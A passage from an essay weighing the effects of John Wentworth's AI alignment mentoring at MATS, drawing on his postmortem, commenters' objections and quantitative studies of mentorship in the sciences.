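The postmortem is better evidence about the field as a whole, where Wentworth clearly thought his framing had lost. But his cohorts were too small to have changed the field much. Even if all three had about fifteen members, like the first, and he had convinced everyone in them, that would be only 45 people, or 9% of the field's roughly 500 technical researchers. The rest could still have been choosing problems because they were easy.

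He was discouraged about training too. He had tried it "to some extent" and now thought that nothing could replace years of technical study. He wrote that people generally needed roughly the knowledge and ability of a physicist with a doctorate to make progress on the hardest problems. His earlier guess that the summer training saved people three years was only about their project ideas, so this doesn't quite contradict it, but he no longer saw a short course as the solution.

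Many readers rejected Wentworth's account. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, someone with access to MATS's figures disputed his claim that student clubs supplied most newcomers, saying that only about 20% of scholars in the previous four or so programs had been undergraduates and about half had been working professionals. Leo Gao, a MATS mentor in 2022, argued that most work in any field is poor and that a few people still do good work. Wentworth answered that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular. But he exempted interpretability, which he thought might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long.

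Another commenter, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had mentored at MATS that summer, thought social pressure and the need to apply for grants would push a newcomer toward easy problems, both during the program and afterward. A defender of MATS replied that newcomers could argue with their peers there and drop a useless project when the program ended, and gave Wentworth's own MATS projects as examples of useless ones. Neither described MATS as producing followers of Wentworth.

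The field's direction may also have causes unrelated to his teaching. One commenter thought that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that agent foundations was doomed. Another said that BlueDot, which runs widely used introductory courses on AI safety, had dropped its module on the subject. A newcomer might then never encounter the arguments for working on abstraction.

### Studies of scientific mentors

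Researchers have studied mentorship in established sciences on a much larger scale. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, followed 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics who published between 1960 and 2017. To separate what mentors teach from the tendency of good students to choose good mentors, they compared mentors who would later win a prize with others whose records before the prize were similar on eleven measures, such as citations and number of students.

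Students of the future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes themselves, or 2.1 times after statistical adjustment. But students did better when their topics differed from their mentor's and when they wrote a smaller share of their papers with the mentor. According to Ma and his colleagues, going from writing no papers with the mentor to writing all of them lowers the log odds of a prize by 1.5, which would cut the odds to about 22% of their original value. Their main regression implies a larger drop.

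Ma and his colleagues suggest that good mentors pass on skills that work on new topics, such as how to choose a problem. This would support the approach of Wentworth's exercises, most of which were meant for any science. It would also mean that a scholar who stopped working on abstraction might have learned more from him than one who continued. They also cite an older study of 62 highly productive mentors, who overwhelmingly said their most successful students were those whose careers closely resembled their own. Mentors may be poor judges of their own success, which is a reason for caution about Wentworth's impression that his scholars' project ideas had matured.

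*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) examined 18,856 life scientists who had one mentor for their doctorate and another afterward. It compared the wording of each scientist's abstracts with that of both mentors' abstracts, leaving out papers they wrote together. Scientists who later trained their own students had written abstracts more like their mentors' and were more likely to have had two mentors whose work differed.

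The two studies' findings on whether students should resemble their mentors may be compatible, because the studies measured different things. Liénard and his colleagues mostly looked at papers from the training years and asked who stayed in academic research, while Ma and his colleagues asked who earned major honours over a career. A young scientist could stay close to a mentor's subject at first and later succeed by leaving it. The resemblance might not come from teaching at all, because students often choose mentors whose topics they already like. Neither study reports what share of students keep their mentor's topic, so neither provides a baseline for judging Wentworth's scholars.

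Having more than one mentor seems to help, but it can be risky. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) uses data on more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields. Those with several doctoral supervisors did better on average than those with one. Having supervisors from different intellectual backgrounds made scientists more likely to train many students later, but also more likely to train none. Larsen briefly had more than one mentor, studying under both Wentworth and Soares.

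MATS is only loosely comparable to a doctorate. By MATS's count, the summer 2022 program lasted thirteen weeks, about 5% of a five-year doctorate. Doctoral students also work in fields with accepted methods, journals and jobs, and agent foundations had few of these. A short program might influence newcomers less than a doctorate would, or more if they have no other source of opinions.

The effects of good mentoring may also take a long time to appear. In Ma's study, the future prizewinners' students had weaker records than the comparison group for about ten years after graduating, averaging 28 citations a year against 37, but then overtook it. Wentworth's first cohort finished only four years ago.
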